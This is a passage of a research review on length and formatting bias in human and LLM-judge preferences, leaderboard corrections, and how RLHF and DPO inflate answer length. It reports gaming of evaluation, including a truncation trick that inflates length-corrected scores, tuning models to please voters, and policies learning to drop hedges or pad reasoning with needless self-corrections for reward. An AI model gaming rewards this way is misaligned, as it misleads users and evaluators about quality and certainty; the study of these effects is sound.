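The proof that the errors cancel assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score separately from the feature under test. The first assumption is reasonable for a vowel but doubtful for length, because a model has to leave something out to shorten an answer and invent material to lengthen it.

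In a sample pair from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer lists three benefits of regular exercise, while the long one also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions lower cortisol. A rater might prefer the long answer for that advice, or reject it for phrases such as "muscular fortification". Someone therefore still has to read the longer rewrites and check them for new claims. Even perfect rewrites would show only how raters respond to the kind of length the rewriter produces, which may differ from the kind they see in everyday labelling.

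### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Public rankings of language models have the same problem, and two of them correct for length with a regression. In one of these, AlpacaEval, each model answers 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 judges every answer against one from a fixed baseline model. Each ranked model's score is its average probability of winning.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that a single sentence of instruction could transform this score. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition. Asked to give as much detail as possible, it scored 64.3%, and asked to be concise, 22.9%. They then fitted this equation to the judge's choices:

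P(m beats b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

Here m is the model under test, b is the baseline, and θ is each model's general strength. The difference in length between their answers is d, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The coefficient φ measures how much length helps m against b. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, γ_x, which may affect the two models differently. The function tanh limits the effect of extreme length differences. It equals 0.76 when d is one standard deviation and 0.96 when d is two, and it never exceeds 1.

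The corrected score leaves out the length term, as though every pair of answers had been equally long:

Corrected win rate = 100 × average over instructions of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

With this correction, the baseline's scores varied less, from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for detailed ones. Models with short answers rose in the ranking. A 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places, and Claude 3 Opus gained five. Several open models with long answers fell by eight places, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward long answers.

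The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, whose rankings come from human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase could be chance (p = 0.07). The voters also tended to favour longer answers, so the closer agreement suggests that the judge's bias had been stronger than theirs. It doesn't show that the corrected ranking is free of length bias.

Any published correction can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where they were good and about as long as the baseline's. The truncated answers lost, the regression attributed the losses to their shortness, and the predicted score at equal length rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%. A simpler correction, which averages a model's win rate on its longer answers with its win rate on its shorter ones, was far more vulnerable, with the same truncation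 raising the score by 40.8 points.

Less contrived changes also affect scores. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a model's corrected score varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested in its instructions. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since an answer written to a tight limit can leave out useful content.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

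Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, turns its visitors' votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model a strength β. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, introduced style control by adding four terms:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z values are differences in length and in the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. Each is a relative difference, (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B), rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. Before rescaling, the difference between 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) is 0.02, while that between 40 and 20 is 0.33. The leaderboard then ranks models by β, without the style terms. Arena's formula has one coefficient per feature for all models and questions, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model.

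Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and no formatting feature had one above 0.031. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer on the rescaled measure would win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so an audit that tests formatting without controlling for length can attribute the effect of length to formatting.

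The correction changed the order considerably. The table gives each model's rank before and after LMSYS controlled for all four features.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

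The two small models dropped the most, which suggests that much of their appeal had come from presentation. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the method to cover emojis and emotional tone. Rival leaderboards have also adopted the idea, including the one described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

Arena still uses this approach. According to its *FAQ*, votes count only if visitors cast them before learning the models' names. Arena says it publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists several changes to the method. Since July 2025, the regression has given extra weight to matchups that occur less often. In August 2025, Arena made the ranking without style control the default for search, after finding that style affects votes differently there. In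 May 2026, it added terms to the regression for two new biases in votes from converted one-to-one chats: voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage.

On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and more than 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, seven ahead of the runner-up. A model with a seven-point lead wins about 51% of direct comparisons. On the same scale, the 2024 coefficient for length equals about 43 points per unit, so a modest difference in typical response length could easily reorder the top of an uncorrected ranking. Arena now shows the range of ranks compatible with each model's confidence interval, but that range reflects random variation in votes and would not reveal a bias that most voters share.

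Arena's ranking of AI agents uses votes along with behaviour such as how often users have to correct the agent. In July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company also began ranking models with reward models built on its users' preferences. Those reward models can learn a bias toward longer responses from the votes unless Arena removes it in training.

### The Llama 4 dispute

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, an entry called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked near the top of the leaderboard. The entry differed from the Maverick model that Meta had made available to download. The site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the downloadable version to the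 leaderboard and revised their policy.

The voters' preference for the custom model was real. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's open-source ranking code, fits the plain formula to votes released in July 2025, and the experimental model still comes ninth. The dispute showed that a developer can tune a model to please voters, and that its rating may then be a poor guide to the model people actually get. Adjusting for length can't fix that, because the two are different models. We also can't tell from the rating alone how much of the custom model's success came from style, since tuning can change what a model says as well as how it says it.

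Later that month, the paper *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised the leaderboard more broadly (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). Part of the dispute was about private testing. A company that tests many variants and publishes the best one benefits from luck as well as quality, and it may also pick the variant whose style voters like. Arena replied that the gain from luck is only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes arrive. That gain is small, but it is larger than the seven-point gap between the top two models in November 2026.

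Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants anonymously. A company that wants a score listed before public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the entry if the two differ. Arena keeps scores from anonymous testing marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in. These rules address mismatches between tested and released models, but a company can still tune the model it releases to please voters.

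### Whether the correction removes too much

The main objection to controlling for length is that it also removes credit for useful length. Telling the reader to unplug the kettle first makes an answer longer and better, but the regression treats that sentence the same as a polite closing remark of equal length. LMSYS acknowledges that writing out the steps on a reasoning question may make an answer both longer and more accurate.

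In the 1,000 pairs, the estimated effect of length is 0.39 when the regression has no measure of quality, but only 0.24 of that is bias. If the developer subtracted the full 0.39, the longer of two equally good answers would win about 46% of the time instead of 56%, so the correction would create a bias against length.

Leaderboards should usually do better than this, because each model's strength term captures its average quality. But that term doesn't capture how quality varies between a model's answers. If a model writes at length mainly when a question needs it, the regression will attribute some of the resulting wins to length rather than to the model's strength.

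Defenders of the correction can point out that a model still earns credit for extra words when they help more than usual, because the additional wins raise the model's own coefficient. The uncorrected score has a worse flaw, since the same model could go from 50% to 64.3% on AlpacaEval just by being told to give more detail. Readers who value thoroughness can consult Arena's uncorrected ranking.

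That defence works best when the value of length is similar across questions, and Arena's experience with search suggests that it isn't. Dubois and colleagues also describe the comparison at equal length as a simplifying assumption. Many questions have no natural length at which to compare two models, and cutting an answer to match a shorter one might remove the step that made it better. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which would separate their effects from those of quality more directly. A developer with a fixed set of labels has an easier task than a leaderboard with nine million votes, because checking the quality of a few thousand pairs is feasible.

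## How reward models and training enlarge the bias

Checking a few thousand pairs can show how strongly a set of labels favors length, but a model trained on those labels may favor it much more. For example, if raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 56% of the time, a policy trained on their choices could end up writing the longer answer almost every time. The bias can grow when a reward model learns from the labels, because it can attribute some of the effect of quality to length. It can grow again when the policy learns to score well, because a small difference in score can greatly change what the policy writes.

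### How length takes credit for quality

A reward model can easily learn to detect length, because the answers in nearly every pair clearly differ in length. Quality is much harder to detect. To mark down a false claim that vinegar voids a kettle's warranty, the model needs information about warranties, and the labels won't help if the raters missed the error.

Suppose that the score that best explains the raters' choices is:

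score = a × quality + b × length

Here b is the raters' length bias. Suppose longer answers tend to be better, so that quality equals c times length plus a remainder unrelated to length. A reward model that couldn't detect quality at all would then give length a weight of b + a × c. Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. The weight on a variable in the model includes the effect of a missing variable to the extent that the two are correlated.

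Real reward models detect quality to some degree. Let k be the reliability of a reward model's estimate of quality among answers of the same length, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The weights that fit the labels best are then:

- Weight on estimated quality: k × a
- Weight on length: b + (1 − k) × a × c

As k falls, the reward model gives less weight to quality and more to length. In the audit of 1,000 pairs, the estimated effect of length was 0.24 when the regression included a measure of quality and 0.39 when it didn't, so a × c is about 0.15. A reward model with a k of 0.5 would give length a weight of about 0.24 + 0.075, or 0.32. If the raters had no length bias, the same reward model would still give length a weight of about 0.08. The formula is exact for linear regression but approximate here.

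This extra weight is reasonable as long as the reward model scores answers like those in its training data. Longer answers in that data are better on average, and length helps predict which one raters will choose. The weight becomes a problem when length changes without a change in quality, as in a padded answer.

Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about reward models in general. Training compresses many human standards into a single number, which preserves features that are easy to represent, such as length, better than subtler ones, such as conciseness.

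Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *A Long Way to Go*, where they trained reward models on three public datasets. The table compares how often the longer answer was preferred in each dataset with how closely the reward model's scores followed length. The correlations are averages over sets of eight answers to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
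|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, labelled by people | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Technical questions, ranked by upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| Dialogue, with synthetic labels | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

On the web questions, people chose the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, but length accounted for about half of the variation in the reward model's scores between answers to the same question (a correlation of 0.72). These findings are compatible because the model had apparently learned little else that could make the scores differ. It was only six percentage points more accurate than the rule "pick the longer answer".

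Singhal and colleagues also tracked how confidently the reward models ranked each training pair. For most pairs, confidence stayed near zero, which means the models barely learned to tell the two answers apart. The pairs they ranked confidently and correctly were mostly ones in which the longer answer had won, while those they ranked confidently but wrongly were usually ones in which the shorter answer had won. The models may therefore have learned much of their preference for length from a minority of easy pairs.

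### Where reward models and people disagree

To test whether reward models simply copy human raters, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared how four reward models and human raters judged the same controlled pairs, which tested for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and their majority verdict counted as the human preference. All four reward models were trained on the same public preference dataset, so the researchers could also search that data for the source of any bias.

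Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%, so the reward models were close to neutral about jargon and people clearly disliked it. The two agreed most on lists, where the reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did.

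On average, the reward models and LLM judges contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Some of that disagreement comes from noise in the human verdicts. The reported agreement rate for the length pairs implies that all three people agreed on only about one pair in six, and even a perfect model would often contradict a two-to-one vote that could easily have gone the other way. But noise can't explain why the correlations have opposite signs, because random votes would pull the human correlation towards zero, not below it. The gap for length is also too large to be chance, since the 95% interval around the human figure of 33.7% runs from about 24% to 44%.

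The evidence on vagueness is weaker. The questions used to test it needed specialist knowledge, so the researchers, who knew the study's purpose, judged the answers themselves.

The training data partly explains the results. In the sample of ordinary pairs described earlier, answers with jargon or lists won more often than answers without them. Jargon in ordinary answers may often come with real expertise. When people saw the same content with and without jargon, they usually chose the plain version, but the reward models did not show this preference. As the omitted-variable argument predicts, the models had learned to reward jargon for the quality of the answers that contained it, and they still rewarded it when the quality was the same. They therefore did more than reproduce the raters' preferences, because they applied a pattern from ordinary pairs to cases in which people judge differently.

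Length fits this explanation less well. Its correlation with winning was about the same in the training sample as in the controlled pairs, where people tended to choose the shorter version. A simple preference for longer answers in the training labels therefore can't explain why the reward models favour length. They may have learned to favour it from features that often accompany length, such as lists, or the preference may come from the language models they were built on, but the study doesn't test either idea. Different people judged the controlled pairs and labelled the training data, which may also explain some of the gap between the reward models' preferences and those of the human judges.

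### How a small difference in score becomes a long answer

The second stage depends on how training uses the scores. The policy's goal is a high average score minus β times its drift from the starting policy. As Lamparth and colleagues set out, the policy that best meets this goal has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability of answer y under the starting (reference) policy, and r(y) is the answer's score. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one.

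Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write a short answer and a longer one of the same quality, and the longer one scores 0.24 higher. Raters choose the longer answer 56% of the time, or 1.27 times as often as the shorter one. If β is 1, the trained policy also writes the longer answer 1.27 times as often. With the same labels and a β of 0.05, the ratio becomes exp(0.24/0.05), or about 122, and the policy writes the longer answer more than 99% of the time.

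The effect on average length also depends on how much the starting policy's answers vary. Suppose their lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, every 100 extra tokens add 0.24 to the score, and length is unrelated to everything else that affects the score. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(0.0024 × length/0.05) gives another bell curve of the same width, centred further to the right:

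increase in mean length = slope × variance / β = 0.0024 × 2,500 / 0.05 = 120 tokens

The average answer grows from 200 tokens to 320, a length that fewer than 1% of the starting policy's answers reached. In this example, length is unrelated to the rest of the score, so the extra 120 tokens don't make the answers better.

Doubling β to 0.1 would halve the increase from 120 tokens to 60. Doubling the standard deviation to 100 instead would quadruple the increase to 480 tokens, because a policy that already produces some very long answers can easily produce more of them.

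The scale of a reward model's scores also affects how much longer answers become. If the scores all doubled, the model would rank every pair of answers as before, but the increase in length would double to 240 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models with identical rankings can therefore produce different policies. A test that only checks how often a reward model picks the right answer can't detect this difference in scale.

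The example is simplified. Real training usually stops before it reaches the best possible policy, and a reward model may stop rewarding length once answers get very long. The starting policy's longer answers may also be better, in which case favouring them raises quality too. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the added length is useful.

### How much of the early gains came from length

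Singhal and colleagues used their three reward models to train policies from Llama-7B, a small language model by today's standards. To measure how much of the score gain came from longer answers, they grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared scores within each group. If a policy had improved only by writing more, answers of equal length would score no better after training than before.

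They also repeated the training without a learned reward model, rewarding answers only for how close they came to a target length of 156, 250 or 120 tokens, depending on the dataset. Simulated raters built from language models compared the resulting answers with those from the starting policy.

| Result | Web questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
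| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of score gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight starting answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On the web questions, only about 2% of the gain in score remained when answers of equal length were compared. This figure is rough because few answers from before and after training were similar in length. In a run with a larger β, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. The technical answers were already near the maximum length before training, so they had less room to gain by getting longer. This may be why half of their improvement came from something other than length.

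The length-only reward produced about the same win rates as the learned reward models. The simulated raters may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy worked less well, even though on the web questions and dialogue those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting policy discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Training for length can thus improve content somewhat, and the learned reward models added little beyond that.

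The experiment also allows a rough check of the formula for the increase in length. The researchers tripled β from 0.04 to 0.12, which, according to the formula, should have cut the increase to a third. On the web questions it fell further, from 130 tokens to 20. On the technical questions it hardly changed, and in dialogue it rose slightly, from 35 tokens to 38. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why length grows than for predicting how much it will grow in a particular run.

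These results are from 2023 and come from policies and reward models much weaker than current ones. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) adds that this line of evidence comes from chat models trained with RLHF, and that its implications for models that also process images had not been tested.

### Length growth without a separate reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on labelled pairs, but it has the same problem. It starts from the same objective as RLHF, so the same formula describes its best possible policy. If the labels imply that 100 extra tokens add 0.24 to the reward, a policy that fits them must favour long answers as strongly as one trained with a separate reward model.

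In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. They used two datasets in which the chosen answers were, on average, only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data and 37.9 against 35.2 in a set of Reddit post summaries. After training, the model's answers were on average twice as long as those in the data. A smaller β led to longer answers, as the formula predicts.

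Comparing a difference of three or four tokens with a doubling in length somewhat overstates the amplification, because a small average difference can accompany a clear preference for the longer answer, as with the HH-RLHF figures earlier.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) may itself add to the growth in answer length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that a policy usually gives a long answer a lower probability than a short one, since the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training mainly changes the probability of the longer answer, raising it when that answer is chosen and lowering it when the shorter one is. Lowering it doesn't necessarily make the short answer more likely, so the effects of the two kinds of pair don't cancel out, even if the data contains equal numbers of each.

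This argument is suggestive but not conclusive. DPO's loss depends on log probabilities, and it pushes the chosen answer's log probability up exactly as hard as it pushes the rejected answer's down. How much the imbalance matters in practice depends on how the network responds to the two pushes. Even so, *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) described overlong answers as a well-recognised limitation of DPO and traced them to both the data and the method.

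### LLM judges

Developers also use LLM judges to label pairs, so a judge's preference for length or formatting can enter training just as a rater's can. In a 2024 study by Chiang and Lee, described by Borisov and colleagues, GPT-4 tended to prefer long answers to simple questions even when only the short answer was right. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three later judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on their controlled pairs. The judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the more flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

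Two studies seem to disagree about whether judges still favour length. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 judges compare ordinary pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a widely used set of human-labelled comparisons. No judge's verdicts had a correlation above about 0.01 with the difference in length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs in which one version was a padded copy of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A second test used the same measure for answers with headings and lists against plain prose with the same content.

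All five of Soumik's judges were also in the larger study, so their results can be put side by side.

| Judge | Preference for padded version | Preference for formatted version | Correlation with length in ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.0031 |
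| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.0035 |

Llama chose the padded version much more often than the original, yet its verdicts on ordinary pairs barely correlated with length. The padded pairs are the better test of length bias because the correlation in ordinary pairs, like the raw win rate, mixes length with quality, so a value near zero can hide a bias. Norman and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the one set of instructions they gave the judges.

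There are also only 50 pairs, so the margin of error on each score is up to about 0.28. The preference for padding is clear for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro and borderline for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the results for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no preference. The padding may also have added something useful in places. Another test suggests that the judges can recognise when extra length is useful. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges chose the longer, complete version at least 88% of the time.

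Formatting had a larger effect than length for every judge except Llama, though both effects were small for GPT-4o. On 30 of the formatting pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it at least 73% of the time. A developer who corrects an LLM judge's labels only for length could therefore leave a larger bias in place.

### Do current reward models still favour length?

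Some newer reward models favour concise answers, at least in mathematics. In Fein and colleagues' test with short and padded solutions, all five reward models had a statistically significant length bias, but its direction varied. The oldest, which the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, did no better than chance when correct and incorrect solutions were of ordinary length. It chose the correct solution much more often when that solution was padded, so it was apparently responding to length rather than correctness. Several of the other four, from the Skywork and Allen AI families, were less likely to choose a correct solution when it was padded.

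The developers of the newer models selected their training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. This is plausible, but the old and new models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data selection. School mathematics is also a special case, because a correct solution can be short and a long one gives more opportunities for a confusing step. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a preference for longer answers in an earlier generation of Skywork models, but they used everyday questions. No test described here gives both generations the same questions, so part of the apparent reversal may come from the subject matter.

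Other figures for current models are harder to interpret. Lamparth and colleagues scored answers to the AlpacaEval instructions with the same five reward models and found an average absolute correlation of 0.316 between score and length, which doesn't show whether longer answers scored higher or lower. The figure also pools answers to different instructions, but a reward model's scores are only comparable between answers to the same instruction. If some instructions call for long answers and those answers tend to get high scores, the pooled correlation will be high even if length has no effect on the scores of answers to the same instruction.

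The reward models favour confidence more consistently. Fein and colleagues added a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Human raters also tend to penalise expressions of doubt, so this preference may come from the labels. Training on these scores would reward a policy for dropping its hedges whether or not it is right. More generally, Wang and colleagues survey evidence that training can make wrong answers more likely to win approval, for example by teaching a policy to support them with confident but invented reasoning.

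Length bias can also affect the training of models that reason step by step. Some reward models score each step of a solution, and Wang and colleagues cite a study in which longer steps earned higher scores even when the logic was the same. They also describe policies that learned to repeat thoughts or "correct" themselves needlessly when dense reasoning earned higher rewards.

It is less clear whether this has made the chatbots people use wordier. Borisov and colleagues gave 76 models prompts that need only a short answer and measured how many characters each model added beyond the minimum. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest, added the least, averaging about 23 characters across the three types of prompt. GPT-5.2 had the ninth-lowest average, at about 87. Newer models tended to add more, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 among the 57 models with known dates, which could easily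 be chance. Developers also choose a style for their products, so the extra words can't all be attributed to biased reward models. The tests date from around the end of 2025 and don't include today's leading models.

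## Designing the labelling task so that raters judge content

Some of the length bias in a reward model starts in the labels, and the designer of the labelling task can reduce it. The designer decides which answers raters compare, who the raters are, what they do before choosing and what they record. Researchers have tested some of these design decisions directly, though mostly for their effect on accuracy or speed rather than on length bias. Support for the others comes from psychology experiments or from reasoning about how labels become training data.

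### Which answers to pair

Raters can't favour the longer answer if both have the same length. A developer can give both models the same length limit, such as 150 words, and drop any pair whose lengths still differ by more than a tenth. The developer can also generate several answers to each question and pair those closest in length. In the earlier example, answers averaged 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50. Two random answers would fall within 20 tokens of each other only about 22% of the time, so a developer who paired answers at random would have to generate four or five pairs to keep one.

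Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a new interface for raters in *DxHF*. They left out pairs whose answers differed by more than 30 words, because people may favour verbose answers. They did this to protect their experiment and did not test whether matching answers by length improves labels.

Matching answers by length also limits what a reward model can learn. The model learns from the differences between two answers, so if length never differs, the labels carry no information about what extra length is worth. The model could still favour long answers, for example because it has learned to reward lists, which usually accompany length. Matched pairs also can't teach it that telling the reader to unplug the kettle is worth an extra sentence. A safer set would consist mostly of matched pairs, with some pairs of unequal length in which someone has checked whether the extra content helps.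 The word limit must also suit the question. A limit of 150 words may be plenty for a question about a kettle but too short for one about tax, in which case raters would compare two incomplete answers.

Answers of equal length can still differ in layout, jargon and tone. A developer can remove these differences by having a language model rewrite both answers in one plain style and showing raters only the rewrites. The developer can then attach the raters' label to the original answers, so that the reward model is trained on the original style with a label that style did not influence. The case for this method is an inference from the double-rewriting experiments, in which rewriting also corrected spelling mistakes that the researchers wanted to keep. A rewriter could likewise correct a false claim or drop a justified "probably", so someone should compare each answer's claims before and after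 rewriting and discard the pair if any have changed. Raters who see only the rewrites can't judge whether the originals were clear or well organised, so the developer needs a smaller, separate set of labels for that.

### Who rates, and how much time they get

Experts notice more errors, but the comparisons described earlier give little reason to think they are less biased toward longer answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 pairs of responses from the chipmaker Nvidia. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions and experience as software engineers for programming questions. They agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, but the researchers calculated this after discarding the most discrepant votes and the pairs on which raters still disagreed widely. Raters can also agree because they all like longer answers,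 so high agreement is not evidence against length bias.

Expertise helps little if raters only skim, as many of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* must have done. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters who compared long answers to deliberately difficult questions took an average of 419 seconds (about seven minutes).

Checking facts takes longer still. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers check single sentences from AI answers. In the first round, they checked about 25 an hour. At that pace, checking two ten-sentence answers would take 48 minutes. Few developers can afford that for every pair, so checkers should concentrate on claims that could decide the comparison, which are mainly those found in only one of the answers. Paying raters by the hour instead of by the pair would also avoid penalising careful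 checking. If raters finish faster than anyone could read both answers, the time allowance or the pay is probably wrong.

Developers often collect several votes on each pair and keep the majority verdict, which reduces random mistakes. In that first round, individual raters judged 75.1% of sentences correctly, while the majority verdict was correct for 80.6%. But voting can enlarge a bias that raters share. If each rater independently chooses the longer of two equally good answers 56% of the time, a majority of three will choose it 59% of the time and a majority of five 61%. The reward model's score margin for the longer answer would grow from 0.24 to 0.36 with three raters and 0.45 with five. Training on every vote separately avoids this increase.

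### What to tell raters

A good rule about length is hard to write. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published the guidelines for an earlier Nvidia dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters had to prioritise following the user's request, then correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. Under clarity, they had to penalise needless verbosity and irrelevant extras. If two answers were otherwise tied, they had to prefer the shorter one.

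However, two of the worked examples in the same guidelines favour answers with more information. In one, about photosynthesis, the better answer is longer and better formatted, and the sample justification lists its additional facts as a strength. In the other, about renewable energy, extra information is the main reason for the preference. That information may well be useful, but raters could conclude from these examples that more information is better. The guidelines also rank formatting above clarity even when the user didn't ask for a particular format, which could create a formatting bias. The researchers did not compare raters who had the concision rule with raters who didn't, so its effect is unknown.

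Breaking ties in favour of the shorter answer also carries a risk. If two answers contain the same information, the shorter one deserves to win because it saves the reader time. But a rater who skims may overlook a warning in the longer answer, consider the two tied, and vote against useful content. A more specific instruction is to look at each passage that appears in only one answer and ask whether this reader would miss it if it were cut. The examples should include a longer answer that wins because it contains a necessary step and a longer answer that loses because of padding.

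There is little evidence that general warnings against being swayed by length work. In psychology experiments, warning people that some statements might be false did not reliably reduce the effect of repetition. Jain and colleagues warned raters in several places that material from an AI assistant could be misleading, but some still relied on it too much. Warnings could also backfire, since Oppenheimer's readers overcorrected when they noticed that a text was hard to read for an irrelevant reason. These findings may not carry over to length, but if they do, a warning might change nothing, or it might lead raters to reject long answers that contain something the reader needs.

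### Checking claims before choosing

Raters could judge the truth of individual claims before they say which answer they prefer. The main argument for this order is an inference from psychology experiments, in which repetition does little to raise belief in a statement if people judged its truth when they first read it. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) found this again with claims about invented products. When 527 people only read the claims at first, they later rated the repeated ones truer than new ones. In a second experiment, participants judged the claims' truth from the start, and the difference disappeared.

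Showing participants in the first experiment whether a claim came from advertising or a scientific study had no clear effect on their later ratings. Both experiments were about repetition, though, whereas the problem for raters is usually polish or length. Participants also rated the truth of claims rather than choosing between answers.

Shi and colleagues built DxHF, an interface that uses GPT-4 to split each answer into short claims, shows the less relevant claims in paler text and links similar claims across the two answers. Raters can still read the original answers. In the experiment, 160 crowd workers each judged five pairs with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Their choices matched the existing labels 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it. The gain was larger, at 6.4 percentage points, among the 138 workers who were not always fully certain. DxHF added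 an average of 18 seconds per comparison.

These results are encouraging but cover only ten pairs. The existing labels also came from HH-RLHF, which Wang and colleagues criticise in *HelpSteer3-Preference* for its low quality. If a quarter of those labels were wrong at random, a 4.7-point gain in agreement would correspond to a gain of about 9 points in the share of correct choices. If the original raters shared a bias with the new ones, some of the gain might not reflect better judgment. Because the researchers excluded pairs with large differences in length, the experiment can't show whether DxHF reduces length bias.

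Splitting answers into separate claims could worsen the bias toward longer answers, because a list makes it easier for raters to count arguments instead of weighing them. A designer could avoid this by mixing the claims from both answers and removing the ones they share. Raters would then check the remaining claims without knowing which answer each came from. To test whether raters are checking, the designer can plant a few false claims and count how many they accept.

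### Separate scores for correctness and verbosity

Raters can score several qualities instead of making one overall choice. In the *HelpSteer* (2023) dataset, about 200 raters scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Scoring also scales better than comparing every pair when a question has many answers. Ten answers require ten sets of scores but 45 comparisons.

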